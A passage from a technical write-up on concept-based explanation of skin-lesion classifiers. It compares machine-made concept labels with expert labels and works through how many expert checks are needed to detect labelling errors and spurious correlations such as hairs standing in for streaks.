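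VH-CBM doesn't produce a CAV for an existing classifier, since it works in the space of CLIP or DINOv3. A user could take the images it scores as most likely to show a concept, run them through the classifier, and train a CAV on their activations. The CAV would inherit any systematic mistakes in how VH-CBM spreads labels between images. If CLIP groups skin photographs by lighting, for example, a label for "irregular streaks" will spread to other photographs with the same lighting.

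### Machine labels against specialists' labels

*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) describes three dermatology collections. SkinCon and DermaCon-IN have manual labels that experts have validated, and MILK10k has machine-made concept probabilities from an image-text model trained on medical literature.

In the VH-CBM experiments on skin lesions, general-purpose machine labels fell well short of expert labels. An expert had assigned each of about 10,000 images to one of seven types of lesion, and the bottleneck models used these types as their concepts. The three models with machine labels had AUCs of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.57, close to chance. With expert labels for 4.8 per cent of the training images, VH-CBM reached 0.88 using CLIP and 0.92 using DINOv3. An ordinary bottleneck model with all the expert labels reached 0.91.

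The machine labels were almost useless here. But these "concepts" are diagnoses, while a TCAV user would want signs such as streaks or a veil, which could be easier or harder for a machine to recognise. CLIP and Grounding DINO are also general models, and the medical model behind MILK10k, which the experiment did not include, might do much better.

### Checking machine labels against a small expert sample

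A hospital can have an expert check some of the machine's labels before using them. Checking 50 positive labels for each of 20 concepts takes about an hour and a half at 5 seconds per label. This is enough to reveal a labeller that is wrong half the time, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. If an expert confirms 90 out of 100 positive labels, the true share of correct positive labels could easily be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent.

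Missed examples are much harder to find. Suppose a concept appears in 2 per cent of the images and the machine misses half of them. About 1 per cent of the images it labels "absent" then show the concept. An expert who checks 100 of those images has a 37 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, and needs to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Misses matter less for a CAV with random contrast images, as long as the machine doesn't consistently miss one form of the concept.

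The pattern of the errors matters more than their number, but it is hard to measure with a small sample. With 100 checked images and a layer of 512 activations, a correlation between the errors and an activation must exceed about 0.38 to remain significant after correction for 512 tests. The average correlations in the faithfulness study were around 0.15. Inspecting the mislabelled images is more practical. If eight of the ten images wrongly labelled "irregular streaks" show hairs across the lesion, a dermatologist will probably notice, and can then collect images with hairs but no streaks to test whether the CAV distinguishes the two.

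Another model could do the checking more cheaply. For each of 60 concepts, Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4o two groups of bird photographs, one that activated the concept strongly and one chosen at random, and it picked out the first group 77 per cent of the time. But a direction could pass this test by tracking a feature that merely accompanies the concept, and two models trained on similar captions may well make the same mistakes.

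Checking machine-made labels against a sample labelled by an expert can also miss errors. If every lesion with irregular streaks in the sample also has hairs, a CAV for hairs will agree with the expert on all of those images. Only images with one feature but not the other would show the error, and such cases may be rare at the hospital.
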